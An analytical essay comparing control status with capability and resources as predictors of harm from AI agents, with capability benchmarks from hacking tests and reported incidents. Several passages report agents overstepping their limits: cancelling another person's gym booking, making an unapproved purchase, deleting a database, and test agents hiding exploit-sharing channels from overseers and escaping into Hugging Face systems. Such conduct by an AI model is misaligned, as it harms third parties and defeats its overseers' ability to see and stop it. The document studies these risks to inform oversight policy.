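# Whether control or capability and resources better predict harm from an AI agent

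## What is being compared: control, capability, resources and harm

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a command line or a payment account. Agents book appointments, answer correspondence and write and run software, and some have broken into other people's computer systems during an ordinary task. People tend to judge how dangerous an agent is in one of two ways. Some look first at whether anyone controls it, and worry most about agents that act without human direction or that nobody can switch off. Others look first at what the agent can do and at the money, computing power and access it has. They treat control as secondary because a criminal can have firm control of a very harmful agent, while an agent that nobody controls may hurt no one if it has little skill and no money.

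Some people think control better predicts harm, and others think capability and resources do. They mostly agree that a highly capable, well-supplied agent that nobody can stop is more alarming than a weak one under close supervision. They disagree about mixed cases, such as a highly capable agent under close supervision or a weak one that nobody can stop. The disagreement matters in practice because a government or company with limited staff has to choose which agents to watch. The first view supports monitoring and off switches, while the second supports limits on who may use the strongest models and with what access.

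### Agents and what they can do

The term "AI agent" has no settled meaning. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, point out that computer scientists have used the word in different ways since the 1970s and that the leading companies still do. OpenAI emphasizes independence from the user, who hands over a task, while Anthropic emphasizes that a language model directs its own steps and choice of tools. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, go further and define an agent as a system that pursues goals "with little to no human oversight". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses the same words.

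If the definition of an agent requires minimal human oversight, it excludes closely supervised agents. Control status then barely varies among the agents that remain, so it cannot predict much about harm. Defining an agent as a system that pursues a goal by taking steps and using tools avoids this problem because it allows any amount of supervision.

Capability is what an agent can accomplish given suitable tools and access, and tests of skill measure it. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an agent's capabilities, the behaviours it can produce under ideal conditions, from its propensities, the behaviours it tends to show in real use. For example, the ability to find a security flaw in a website is a capability, while how readily an agent exploits the flaw when a task stalls is a propensity, which a test of skill does not measure.

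Resources are the money, compute, accounts and running copies an agent can draw on. Compute means the chips, software and data centres that AI systems need. Capability depends partly on resources, because developers can get better results from the same model by letting it use more compute while it works on a problem. This is one reason to group the two together in this comparison.

Reach is the number and importance of the systems and people an agent can affect. Permissions are what somebody has authorised it to do, as distinct from what it is able to do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly distinguishes the criticality of the systems around an agent, the agent's access and its permissions. It gives the example of an agent with access to cloud computing, which, unlike a customer-service chatbot, would have the opportunity to create new computing resources or copy out a model's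 weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), security agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom jointly state that the privileges an organisation assigns to an agent directly determine the level of risk it can introduce. This is true only where other computers enforce the limits. In *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, Bouke (2026) audited 22 reports of incidents in which agents went beyond their approved limits, and found that in 20 of them the surrounding environment allowed the out-of-scope action to take effect. That proportion is probably so high partly because blocked attempts are seldom reported. Even so, it suggests that what an agent can affect depends partly on its surroundings, and that a list of its permissions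 can badly understate it.

Harm means damage to people, their property or the institutions they rely on, ranging from a lost place in a fitness class to mass death. Severity is the amount of harm that results if a harmful course of action begins. The time to stop is how long it takes from the start of the harmful activity to its effective end. Risk combines severity with probability, so an agent can pose a high risk if it often does small damage or has a slight chance of doing enormous damage.

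### Control status and its four parts

Control status has four parts, which are whether someone directs the agent, whether someone knows what it is doing, whether someone can stop it, and whether someone answers for what it does. An agent is controlled if its operator directs it, can see what it does and can stop it. The operator's purposes don't matter, so a thief's agent can be controlled. An agent is uncontrolled if it acts without effective human direction or if nobody can stop it. Answerability is not part of either definition, but it affects whether the people who could control an agent have any reason to do so.

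An Australian case from August 2026 shows how direction can fail while the rest of control mostly stays in place. Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout*, drawing on a report by Australia's ABC News, describes how a man called Andrew used OpenClaw to book his morning gym classes. OpenClaw is a program that lets an AI model operate websites, calendars and email on a user's behalf. The agent found a way around the gym's booking limits and secured classes months ahead. Andrew then asked whether it could move him up a waitlist. The booking software did not check whether users had the right to cancel other people's reservations, so when the agent tried cancelling the reservation of the customer in first place, it succeeded, and Andrew moved from fourth to third. He asked the agent to put the other customer back, but it could not.

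Andrew gave the agent a goal but not a method. It is a little unclear how far he directed even the second step. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that he asked the agent to move him up, while Information Age reports that he asked whether it could. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber-security agency, said that the user in this case had not explicitly approved the action. Andrew was running the agent himself and could presumably have shut it down at any moment, but he had no reason to until the other customer had already lost the place, and shutting it down then would not have undone that.

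The story rests largely on Andrew's own account, which many readers doubted because he works for a company that sells AI products. Its value as an illustration depends little on whether his account is reliable, but it is weak evidence of how often agents behave this way.

An operator can also have power over its agents without knowing what they are doing. According to Axios, OpenAI disclosed at the Black Hat security conference that agents in its testing systems had found they could leave messages for later agents, and had built a kind of message board for exchanging exploits and credentials. OpenAI's researchers accidentally wiped the board while dealing with a server outage, without knowing it existed. Within two days the agents had found another channel and resumed. The researchers discovered both boards only when they analysed the agents' behaviour, and by then the agents had got out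 of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. OpenAI ran the infrastructure throughout, but nobody followed up after the wipe because its staff did not know what they had interrupted.

A person could direct an AI agent without being able to stop it, though so far the examples are mostly hypothetical. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes the possibility of someone deliberately instructing an AI system to undermine human control, out of malice or a belief that such systems ought to be free. That person would have directed the agent at the outset but might afterwards be no more able to stop it than anyone else.

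The person directing an agent may also be the wrong one. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical company whose purchasing agent has broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and inherits its privileges, then alters contracts and approves payments. The records look legitimate because a trusted agent made every change. The attacker is directing the agent even though the company can switch it off and has logs that appear to show what it is doing.

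In another of the agencies' scenarios, which concerns answerability, several agents handling planning, retrieval and execution jointly approve a payment that turns out to be wrong. Each agent worked within a narrow remit, the logs are fragmented, and investigators struggle to identify which component or whose design choice caused the error. By contrast, in September 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described to reporters an intrusion in which, according to ABC News' *'Extreme concern': OpenAI agent hacked Australian public health website, prime minister says* (2026), an OpenAI agent had "infiltrated" an Australian public health website. In that case, the government could turn to a named company, whether or not anyone there had directed the intrusion.

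### Autonomy as a design choice

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. It treats autonomy as a deliberate decision, separate from the agent's capability and from the environment it works in. The paper argues against conflating autonomy with capability, as discussions of control often do when they treat an agent that can do more as one that must also do more unsupervised. Its scale has five levels, named for the user's role. From lowest to highest autonomy, they are operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer.

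They vary the user's control while keeping the agent's capability, tools and task the same. In their example, an agent built on a frontier model can browse the web, run code and write documents, and the user asks it to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. At the first level, the user plans the research and the agent offers search terms, summaries and bits of code. At the second, the agent drafts a plan, the two divide the work, and the user can take over at any point. At the third, the agent plans and carries out the work while consulting the user, who can pause it and ask for changes but may not be able to take over.

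Conversely, an agent can be highly autonomous but able to do almost nothing. An example is an agent whose only tool is a calculator, which runs all day in the background doing large volumes of sums that nobody checks. Ranking agents' danger by supervision alone would place it above a powerful agent that asks permission at every step, which seems wrong.

Capability and control are separable, but they can still be correlated. Feng and colleagues accept that capability may influence autonomy, and Stix and colleagues expect growing economic and strategic pressure to give more capable systems broader access and permissions in higher-stakes settings. If the most capable agents are also the least supervised, it will be hard to tell from incident records whether capability or lack of supervision caused the harm.

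The autonomy a designer intends for an agent also differs from its control status, which concerns what actually happens. Feng and colleagues place OpenAI's web-browsing agent Operator at the second level of their autonomy scale, where the user is a close collaborator. OpenAI had trained it to ask for consent before irreversible actions such as purchases. Yet Stix and colleagues cite a case in which a user told Operator only to find the cheapest option and it bought the item. The agent was designed to have low autonomy, but nobody was directing it during that purchase. The "user" on Feng and colleagues' scale may also be another AI system, so a user's close involvement does not guarantee human involvement.

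### Two ways of defining a dangerous AI

The disagreement between the two camps also appears in the definitions that researchers and legislators have written. Yoshua Bengio, in *How Rogue AIs may Arise* (2023), defines a "potentially rogue AI" as an autonomous AI system that could behave in ways "catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humans". The definition depends on how much harm a system could do, so it covers systems that have not yet done anything, and it does not require disobedience. The fastest route Bengio describes is for someone to build such a system with the explicit goal of destroying humanity, in which case the AI would be doing what its maker wanted. The definition still involves control to some extent, because the system has to be autonomous. Bengio has in mind systems that act in the world without a human checking whether their actions are acceptable.

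A bill that the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, which Stix and colleagues quote, defines loss of control mainly by an AI system's behaviour rather than by harm. The definition covers scenarios in which a system acts contrary to its instructions, deviates from rules set by its designers or operators, operates beyond the scope they intended, pursues goals different from theirs, or subverts oversight or shutdown. It also includes a catch-all for unpredictable behaviour, which is the only item that mentions harm.

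These definitions classify the same cases in opposite ways. Andrew's agent fits the senators' wording because it went beyond the scope its user intended, but it falls far outside Bengio's definition. Bengio's central example is an agent that a mass murderer has built and directs, which might not meet the senators' definition as long as it follows instructions. If a criminal tricks a commercial model into ignoring its developer's rules, the agent follows its operator's instructions but not its designer's. Because the bill refers to "designers or operators", this could count as loss of control even though the criminal directs the agent, watches it and can stop it.

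Some definitions of loss of control refer to neither intentions nor damage. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines a loss-of-control scenario as one in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) notes that even scenarios in which nobody can ever regain control would vary in severity and not always end in catastrophe. It nevertheless restricts the term to catastrophic and existential cases, because those call for a different kind of emergency response.

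Counting only catastrophic cases as loss of control is reasonable for emergency planning, but a comparison of predictors needs to define each predictor without mentioning the harm. If only catastrophic cases count, loss of control predicts catastrophe by definition, and no evidence could show otherwise. Bengio's category has a similar problem. It is defined by the capacity for catastrophe, so it can't be used to test whether capability leads to catastrophe.

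Control also has to be assessed before the outcome is known. On the morning before the waitlist episode, an observer would have called Andrew's agent controlled because it had an owner, a task and, presumably, an off switch. Calling it uncontrolled because of what it then did would base the prediction on the result. Slower failures can make this problem worse because, as Stix and colleagues note, people may lose control gradually, with no identifiable moment when it happened.

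### What "better predictor" can mean

A forecast about an agent can concern whether it will do harm, how large the harm will be, or how long the harm will last. The best predictor may differ for each. For instance, control status might help a lot in predicting whether accidents happen and how quickly they end, but very little in predicting their scale. Stix and colleagues separate scale from duration by plotting loss-of-control scenarios by severity (how many people an event affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt). But they used economic impact as a stand-in for both, so their plot cannot show how far severity and persistence vary independently.

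The answer also depends on which agents the forecast covers. Capability and resources vary enormously across all the agents now running, from calculator scripts to the strongest models with large budgets, and would probably account for most of the differences in harm among them. Among a thousand copies of one model with the same tools and budget, capability and resources are identical, so any differences in harm must come from something else, such as supervision, the aims of the people in charge, or luck. Two people can therefore report opposite findings about "AI agents" and both be right about the agents they studied.

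Two claims on behalf of capability and resources need separating. The strong thesis is that control status adds nothing once capability and resources are known. The weak thesis is that it adds less than they do. A little notation makes the difference exact. Let E(C) be the average error of the best possible forecast of harm from control status alone, E(K,R) the average error of the best forecast from capability and resources, and E(C,K,R) the error when the forecaster has all three. The strong thesis states that

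E(C,K,R) = E(K,R).

The weak thesis compares what control status adds to the other two with what they add to it:

E(K,R) − E(C,K,R) < E(C) − E(C,K,R).

The term E(C,K,R) appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves E(K,R) < E(C). This means that someone who could know either an agent's control status or its capability and resources, but not both, would forecast better knowing its capability and resources. The strong thesis implies the weak one, except in the unusual case where forecasts based on control status alone are as good as forecasts based on all three.

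The strong thesis is easy to refute because it claims so much. It is false if, among agents with similar capability and resources, those that nobody watches or can stop do systematically more or less harm than those with an attentive operator. Any test of this has to account for operators' aims, since operators include both hospital administrators and extortionists, and a difference in harm may only reflect who tends to supervise. Such a difference would not refute the weak thesis. That would require showing that, for a stated population of agents and a stated kind of harm, control status alone predicts harm better than capability and resources do.

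The comparison also depends on when resources are measured. An operator who can stop an agent can also cut off its money and compute, and an agent that no one can stop may go on to acquire more of both. If an investigator measures resources after control has already affected them, part of the influence of control will be attributed to resources. The strong thesis could then hold as a statement about forecasting, even though the agent gained enough resources to be dangerous because its operator lost control.

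## How capability, money, compute and reach determine the size of harm

The case for judging agents by their capability and resources is an argument about severity. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An agent can do harm only by having effects on the world.
2. Its skill, resources and access limit those effects.
3. Agents differ in skill, resources and access by factors of thousands.
4. These differences therefore account for most of the difference between agents in how much harm they could do.

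If the argument is sound, it applies equally to an agent that obeys a thief and to one that nobody can stop, because it doesn't depend on who controls the agent or what their aims are.

### Whether the premises hold

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that removing a system's tools does not close every channel of influence, because people may act on its output. An agent that only writes briefings for a finance minister has no payment account, yet a bad briefing could cost the country a great deal. A measure of an agent's access therefore has to include the people who rely on it, although they are harder to count than its passwords.

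The claim that skill limits an agent's effects holds for only some harms. Breaking into a well-secured network takes skill, but causing an accident often doesn't. Stix and colleagues cite an AI system that deleted an entire database despite an instruction not to modify the code. Deleting a database is easy, and the size of the loss depended on what the system could access. An agent can also do harm by failing to act, for example if a hospital relies on it to pass on alarms and it misses some. More skill would then mean less harm. For accidents and omissions, the argument has to rest on access and on how much people depend on the agent.

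Agents can easily differ by factors of thousands in anything countable. One may have a budget of a few dollars and another several million, and one may serve a single household while another serves a whole country's taxpayers. Capability has no comparable unit, so it means little to call one agent a thousand times more skilled than another. It is better to say that some agents can take kinds of action that others cannot, and the argument works just as well with this claim.

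The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that the factors do not offset each other. If the most skilled agents always had the least access, large differences in skill and access could produce small differences in possible harm. This seems unlikely as a general pattern, given the commercial pressure to put strong agents to work. But the defences around an agent also vary a lot, so the same agent might do great damage in one company's network and none in another's. For the argument to hold, those defences have to count as part of access.

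### What capability changes

The clearest recent example of greater capability making a new kind of action possible comes from the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy was the hardest simulated company network the institute had built. According to the institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), it tests whether a model can find its own way into a network that has passed a security design review and has no deliberately planted weakness. The two OpenAI models compromised the network without human help in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. In April, the institute had reported the first model to complete its simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network.

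*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists three ways in which the test behind these figures was easier than a real intrusion: the institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model extra access at the start. The results are therefore much better evidence of the model's capability than of what a member of the public could do to a real company with the released model. The model succeeded in all 12 runs, but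 with so few runs its true success rate could be as low as about 78%, at 95% confidence.

The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is the most useful part for the severity argument. All three models faced Zero Energy with their safeguards off, so the difference in results probably comes mostly from the models themselves.

Other tests show a less abrupt change, with GPT-5.6 Sol weaker than GPT-6 Astra but still succeeding some of the time. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the two models on real software and hardware. Astra's success rate was 63% on easy challenges and 39% on hard ones, against 14% and 17% for Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top tier. On simulated attacks that had to be carried out from start to finish, the average success rate rose from 27% for Sol to 59% for Astra.

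The two sets of results are easier to reconcile if Zero Energy is a long task in which many things have to go right, because a moderate gain in reliability can then look like a sudden new ability. Suppose a job has 50 steps and one failed step ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish the job about once in 200 attempts, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish about 60% of the time. These numbers are only illustrative, since real agents can recover from some mistakes.

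Capability also depends on the software around the model. The consulting firm Booz Allen tested 18 models on breaking into a live network, and only Anthropic's Claude Mythos finished. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a cheap harness, the software that connects a model to its tools and organises its work, then closed the gap. A government that restricted only the strongest models might therefore restrain agents less than it expected, because someone could cheaply improve a weaker model's performance.

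### What compute and money buy

More compute lets an agent work longer on one attempt, make more attempts, or run as more copies. The AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* measures the effect by varying how many tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) an agent may use on each task. In the institute's suite of narrow cyber tasks, success rose steadily with the token budget. Agents solved about 8% of the tasks only when they had at least 10 million tokens, and a few of those tasks took up to 50 million. No model completed the simulated attack on the small network with a budget below 30 million tokens. The institute estimates that this attack would take a human expert about 20 hours.

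The institute also estimated how long a cyber task can be, measured by the time a skilled human would need, before a model's chance of success falls below 80%. For the strongest models, raising the compute budget twentyfold, from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, increased this length about sevenfold, from about two hours to about 14. If the relationship is smooth between those points, each doubling of the budget increased the length by a little over half.

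Extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, as in coding, mathematics and hacking. On a set of healthcare tasks, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. An agent trying to manipulate a person over several weeks gets slow and ambiguous feedback, so extra compute might help it much less, though the institute did not test this.

Repeated attempts can make up for a low success rate, as long as it is not zero. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and 300 give a 95% chance. But if the agent lacks a skill the task requires, every attempt will fail. This is probably part of why the AI Security Institute found that newer models kept improving as their budgets grew, while older models gained less.

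Using more compute to run a model can make up for some missing capability, but inefficiently. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times as much compute to run in order to perform equally well. Models trained with more compute also scored higher at every level of running compute, so the best results required large amounts of both.

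Running more copies of an agent raises output roughly in proportion when the work divides into separate jobs, such as writing to thousands of people. Copies also share their faults. Sienicki and Sienicki note that systems with the same model, data or instructions can produce correlated errors. A fault that would be a nuisance in one agent could become a serious problem if 10,000 copies make the same mistake at once.

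Money buys compute, and it can also buy accounts, software, data and help from people. An agent can pay someone to do physical tasks that it cannot do itself, such as signing for a parcel or standing in a queue. Money can also buy capability if the developer sells access openly, because an operator whose model is not good enough can rent a better one.

Capability can also replace money. In the institute's test, GPT-6.2 Astra achieved the same result as GPT-6 Astra for about 40% of the median cost. A skilled enough agent can do work that a weaker one would have to hire a specialist for, and it may be able to earn money, so a very capable agent's low budget is only modestly reassuring. A criminal with only a few hundred dollars might once have posed little threat to a well-secured company, but that becomes less true as the price of a successful intrusion falls.

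### Reach, and why the factors roughly multiply

Reach determines how many people each success or mistake affects. Andrew's gym-booking agent made one other customer lose a place on a waitlist. If a hospital's appointment system also let users cancel other people's bookings, an equally skilled agent could cancel a patient's surgery. If it could cancel appointments in bulk, it might disrupt the whole hospital.

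A simple formula shows how the factors combine. Suppose an agent, or the person directing it, sets out to do as much damage as possible. Let B be its budget, c the cost of an attempt, q the chance that an attempt succeeds, m the number of people each success affects, and d the average damage to each of them. The expected harm is then

H = (B / c) × q × m × d.

Money and compute raise B, and reach raises m. Capability raises q and lowers c, and it may also raise d. At the median costs in the institute's test, $50,000 would pay for about 300 runs by GPT-6.2 Astra or about 120 by GPT-6 Astra. Judging by GPT-5.6 Sol's results, the same sum would have paid for many failed runs by that model. Costs would be higher and success rates lower against defended companies.

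Because these factors multiply, a value near zero in any one of them can cancel the others. A rich agent that cannot break into anything does no damage by trying, and a brilliant agent in a sealed computer has no one to affect. In the institute's test, the two Astra models compromised a network 23 times but harmed nobody because the company was fictional.

However, the factors are not independent. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had more reach than their testers intended. A skilled agent may be able to raise its m from almost zero to a large value, so the formula is safer for comparing agents as they are than for guaranteeing that one of them will stay harmless.

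Sienicki and Sienicki object to multiplying risk factors as a general rule, because a zero for any one factor makes the total zero. They argue that this has to be justified separately for each route to harm. In one of their examples, a single action with lasting consequences can do great harm even if the system does not keep running. In another, a system with no direct access to tools can do harm because people follow its advice.

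These examples support leaving persistence out of the formula and defining reach by the people affected instead of the tools installed. With those definitions, a true zero in any factor makes the whole product zero, but m and d become hard to estimate before anything has happened. Harm may also grow unevenly. Stealing the same customer records twice does little extra damage, while disabling a second power station might do much more damage than disabling the first if the grid was relying on it. About the most anyone can say is that the factors roughly multiply.

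### Capability and power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. They argue that power matters more than intelligence for understanding AI's effects. Ancient and modern humans differ little biologically, for example, but modern humans can change the planet's climate because they have better knowledge, tools and technology. Making an AI system more capable therefore does not automatically make it more powerful, and one cannot infer much about its danger from a test score without also knowing what the system has access to.

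Joseph Carlsmith puts more weight on cognitive abilities. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), he argues that human cognitive abilities are central to humanity's control over its environment and are nowhere near a hard limit. Brains have limited cells and energy and communicate slowly, and artificial systems already outperform humans at some tasks. But Carlsmith also says that people use these abilities within the culture and technology they inherit, which is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's point.

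The two positions differ mostly in how easily they expect a very capable system to acquire tools and access that nobody gave it. If that is hard, a system's power depends on what people grant it, so capability alone is a poor guide to danger. Capability is a fairly good guide, at least for the strongest systems, if they can easily get those tools and access themselves. The Hugging Face intrusion is some evidence that agents can already widen their own access, although the agents involved started with OpenAI's compute and infrastructure.

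Sienicki and Sienicki think a system's effective power depends on its cognitive capabilities, autonomy, access to resources, delegated authority and coordination with other systems, and on the institutions and controls around it. They add that more of any one factor need not mean more power, because extra resources may be irrelevant to the task or may go towards checking and monitoring.

The list is realistic, but it makes power hard to compare with control, because autonomy and the surrounding controls are partly matters of control status. If "power" includes them, a finding that power predicts harm better than control does would partly be a finding about control. A fair comparison has to define power more narrowly, as capability, resources and reach.

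The word "capability" can hide this problem because its meaning varies. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), which proposes a framework for governing agents, uses "capabilities" to mean the actions an agent can carry out autonomously with the tools and resources it has. Capability in that sense includes access, so it is a much better guide to possible harm than a skill test score.

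### Deployment context, affordances and permissions

Stix and colleagues go further than Narayanan and Kapoor and build a framework for reducing risk that largely leaves out capability. They think capability matters, but they focus elsewhere because researchers have not agreed which capabilities an AI system would need to cause a serious loss of control, which skills make up those capabilities, or at what level they become dangerous. Policymakers can act sooner on three external factors.

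Deployment context combines what an AI system is for with where it operates. A system that transliterates archival documents for an army and one that helps select targets are both in a military environment, but only the second is in what Stix and colleagues call a high-stakes context. They say malfunctions are not necessarily more probable in such a context, but are likely to have worse effects, and complexity or lack of time makes them more likely to spread. Deployment context therefore mainly predicts the severity of harm.

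Affordances are the resources and opportunities that a system's environment gives it to affect the world. A system may be able to write a persuasive email, but it cannot reach anyone with it unless it has a way to send it. Permissions matter only in combination with affordances. For example, permission to publish on a social media site is useless until someone gives the system access to the site, and a system with technical access may still have permission only to read posts.

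The framework's advice is to withhold any affordance the task doesn't require and to minimize permissions for the rest. Assessors can apply this without knowing exactly how capable the system is. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) suggests how they might measure some of these affordances. It examines 177,000 tools for AI agents and classifies them by whether they let an agent perceive, reason or act, and by whether they are narrow or general. Tools for controlling a browser or running arbitrary code widen the range of possible actions the most. A tool that manages bank accounts may be narrower but more consequential.

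Permissions also affect control. Stix and colleagues note that a system with permission to run arbitrary code on a machine can do so without its user's knowledge. Granting that permission makes the agent both more powerful and less supervised, so any harm that follows can be cited as evidence that capability predicts harm better or that control does.

They expect the framework to become less useful as AI improves. Limiting a system's access also makes the system less useful, which adds to the pressure to relax the limits. More advanced systems might persuade people to grant them access, or get around the limits. If so, external factors would be a good guide to the danger from moderately capable agents, but a worse guide to the danger from the most capable ones.

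### Whether a ceiling on harm is a prediction

The main objection to the severity argument is that capability, resources and reach limit how much harm is possible but don't show whether any will occur. *How are AI agents used?* notes, in discussing tools, that a wide range of possible actions is not itself harm. In their account of loss of control, Stix and colleagues describe a "state of vulnerability" in which an AI system has, or could get, enough capability, resources and access to cause a disaster. The disaster also needs a catalyst, either a malfunction or a system whose aims differ from those its developers intended. When people misuse an agent, the catalyst would be the operator's own aims.

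An agent that could do 1,000 times as much harm as another will still do less if the fraction of its potential harm that it actually does is more than 1,000 times smaller. This could easily happen if people take more care with more powerful agents. Banks watch their payment systems more closely than systems that could do less damage, and developers put safeguards on their strongest models. The AI Security Institute had to switch those safeguards off for its test. If precautions increased exactly in step with power, a forecaster would learn nothing about actual harm from differences in potential harm, but a lot from differences in how well people maintained the precautions.

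Supporters of the thesis can reply that a low ceiling on damage is informative by itself. If an agent can do no more than $100 of damage, a regulator can ignore it without asking who runs it or whether anyone is watching it. The regulator can't ignore an agent just because it is under control, since its operator may be a criminal.

They can also point out that if harms vary enormously in size, a few events will make up most of the total. One incident costing $1 billion does as much damage as a million incidents costing $1,000 each, and only an agent with a very high ceiling on the harm it can do can cause it. Someone trying to reduce total harm would do well to look among such agents first, even if nearly all of them never hurt anyone.

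This reply is convincing about how large harm can be, but it does little to help forecast how often harm occurs. It also doesn't help choose between two agents that could each do $1 billion of damage, and a regulator who has already set aside the weak agents would most need help with that choice.

It is also hard in practice to take reassurance from an agent's limited capability, because tests do not measure the most it can do. The AI Security Institute notes that if a model's score is still rising when the compute budget runs out, the score is only a lower bound on its capability. A model that failed a hacking test on a budget of 2.5 million tokens might pass it with 50 million. The Booz Allen result suggests that a better harness can also raise performance cheaply. These uncertainties don't matter for an agent that can only do arithmetic, because it is so far from being able to cause harm.

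## Harmful agents under human control

Three hacking campaigns from 2025 and 2026 are the best evidence that human control does not make AI agents safe, and that regulators should not ignore an agent just because it has an attentive operator. In each campaign, people directed AI agents to break into other organisations' systems, and the agents did more or less what those people wanted.

### The campaign against Taiwan's government

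In July 2026, hackers used a team of AI agents to break into Taiwanese government systems. Dream, an Israeli security company, found an online archive of the agents' working files and published its analysis on August 12. *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (Liu) reports that the agents mapped 21 government systems over four days, cracked 85 user accounts and took 2,500 personnel records. *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach* (Lagonsin, 2026) adds that the agents attacked in 12 waves, with up to eight working at once, and gained lasting access to a government web application.

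The hackers built their system from OpenClaw, the free program Andrew used to book his gym classes, and Hermes, another free program for running agents. Lagonsin describes the underlying models only as public, and the agents exploited familiar kinds of weaknesses. Amir Becker, Dream's strategy chief, said that an operation like this used to require a sophisticated team, a budget and months of work. This one still took some expertise, because someone had to adapt the system carefully to its task and tune how the agents coordinated and made decisions, as Dream points out in a passage quoted in CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan*.

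The measured harm is the accounts and the records, some of which came from the justice ministry. Dream, as quoted by CyberScoop, said only that the agents scanned a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies for weaknesses, though some reports imply that the agents also broke into them. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs said the affected bodies had dealt with the incident. The eventual harm is hard to estimate because stolen personnel records might never be used, or might help a foreign intelligence service blackmail or recruit officials years later.

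It is less clear how closely anyone supervised the agents. Dream calls the attack "near-autonomous" and reports that the agents changed tactics without human intervention. The ministry describes a hybrid of manual work and attacks assisted by AI agents. In *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (Blanchard and Satter, 2026), the security researcher Cris Thomas says that somebody still had to choose the target and set the objective, and that "a capable operator" was in charge. These descriptions are compatible if people launched the campaign, did some of the work and left the agents to handle many details. The operators could presumably also read the agents' files and shut the agents down, so the agents would count as controlled even if nobody watched every step.

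The operators' power to stop the agents did not protect the victims. *China-Linked Hackers Use AI Agents in Autonomous Attack on Taiwan* (Paganini, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that dates the four-day campaign to the start of July. Taiwan's cyber-security institute began issuing warnings on July 20, about two weeks after the campaign ended if both dates are right.

Nobody has confirmed who the operators were. Many experts suspect a link to China, largely because internal documents from the operation were in simplified Chinese. The language is weak evidence of state involvement, since private criminals also write in simplified Chinese and a careful attacker could plant such documents. Dream has not linked the campaign to a state or a named group, and the ministry said only that the attack came from overseas.

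The figures also depend heavily on Dream, which works with governments on security and so has a commercial interest in the threat seeming serious. It declined to share its data with Reuters. The ministry's statement independently supports the claim that hackers used AI agents against government bodies in July, but not the exact counts.

### Espionage and credential theft

It is unclear what the humans did in the Taiwan case. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) gives much more detail about an earlier operation, which the company detected in mid-September 2025. The operators used several instances of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions. If that means about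 five, the agents got into roughly one target in six.

Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to a break-in, using stolen credentials to go further into a network, and deciding which data to take. In one example, the agent spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, and a person spent five to 20 minutes reviewing the results and approving what to take. If the shorter times go together and the longer times go together, the person accounted for only about 4 or 5 percent of the total time but still decided whether the theft went ahead.

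Supervision also made the agents more useful to the attackers. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made up data, such as credentials that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results. Without those checks, they would probably have wasted more time on false leads and stolen less. Better human control can therefore increase harm when the person in control wants to cause it.

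Anthropic does not say when the operation began or how large the losses were. After detecting it, Anthropic spent ten days investigating its extent and banning accounts as it found them. The bans may not have ended the harm, because evidence suggests the attackers had passed their access to other teams for continued use. Anthropic attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign* more cautiously describes the group as having a "likely China nexus".

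A third case involves a suspected criminal with fewer resources. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes an attacker, apparently motivated by money, who broke into one organisation's cloud infrastructure and built a multi-agent system from an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of instructions. In under six hours, the system compromised thousands of third parties' credentials. Google has not publicly named the attacker. The number of stolen credentials is a poor measure of the losses, because some may have been useless and others may have given access to valuable accounts.

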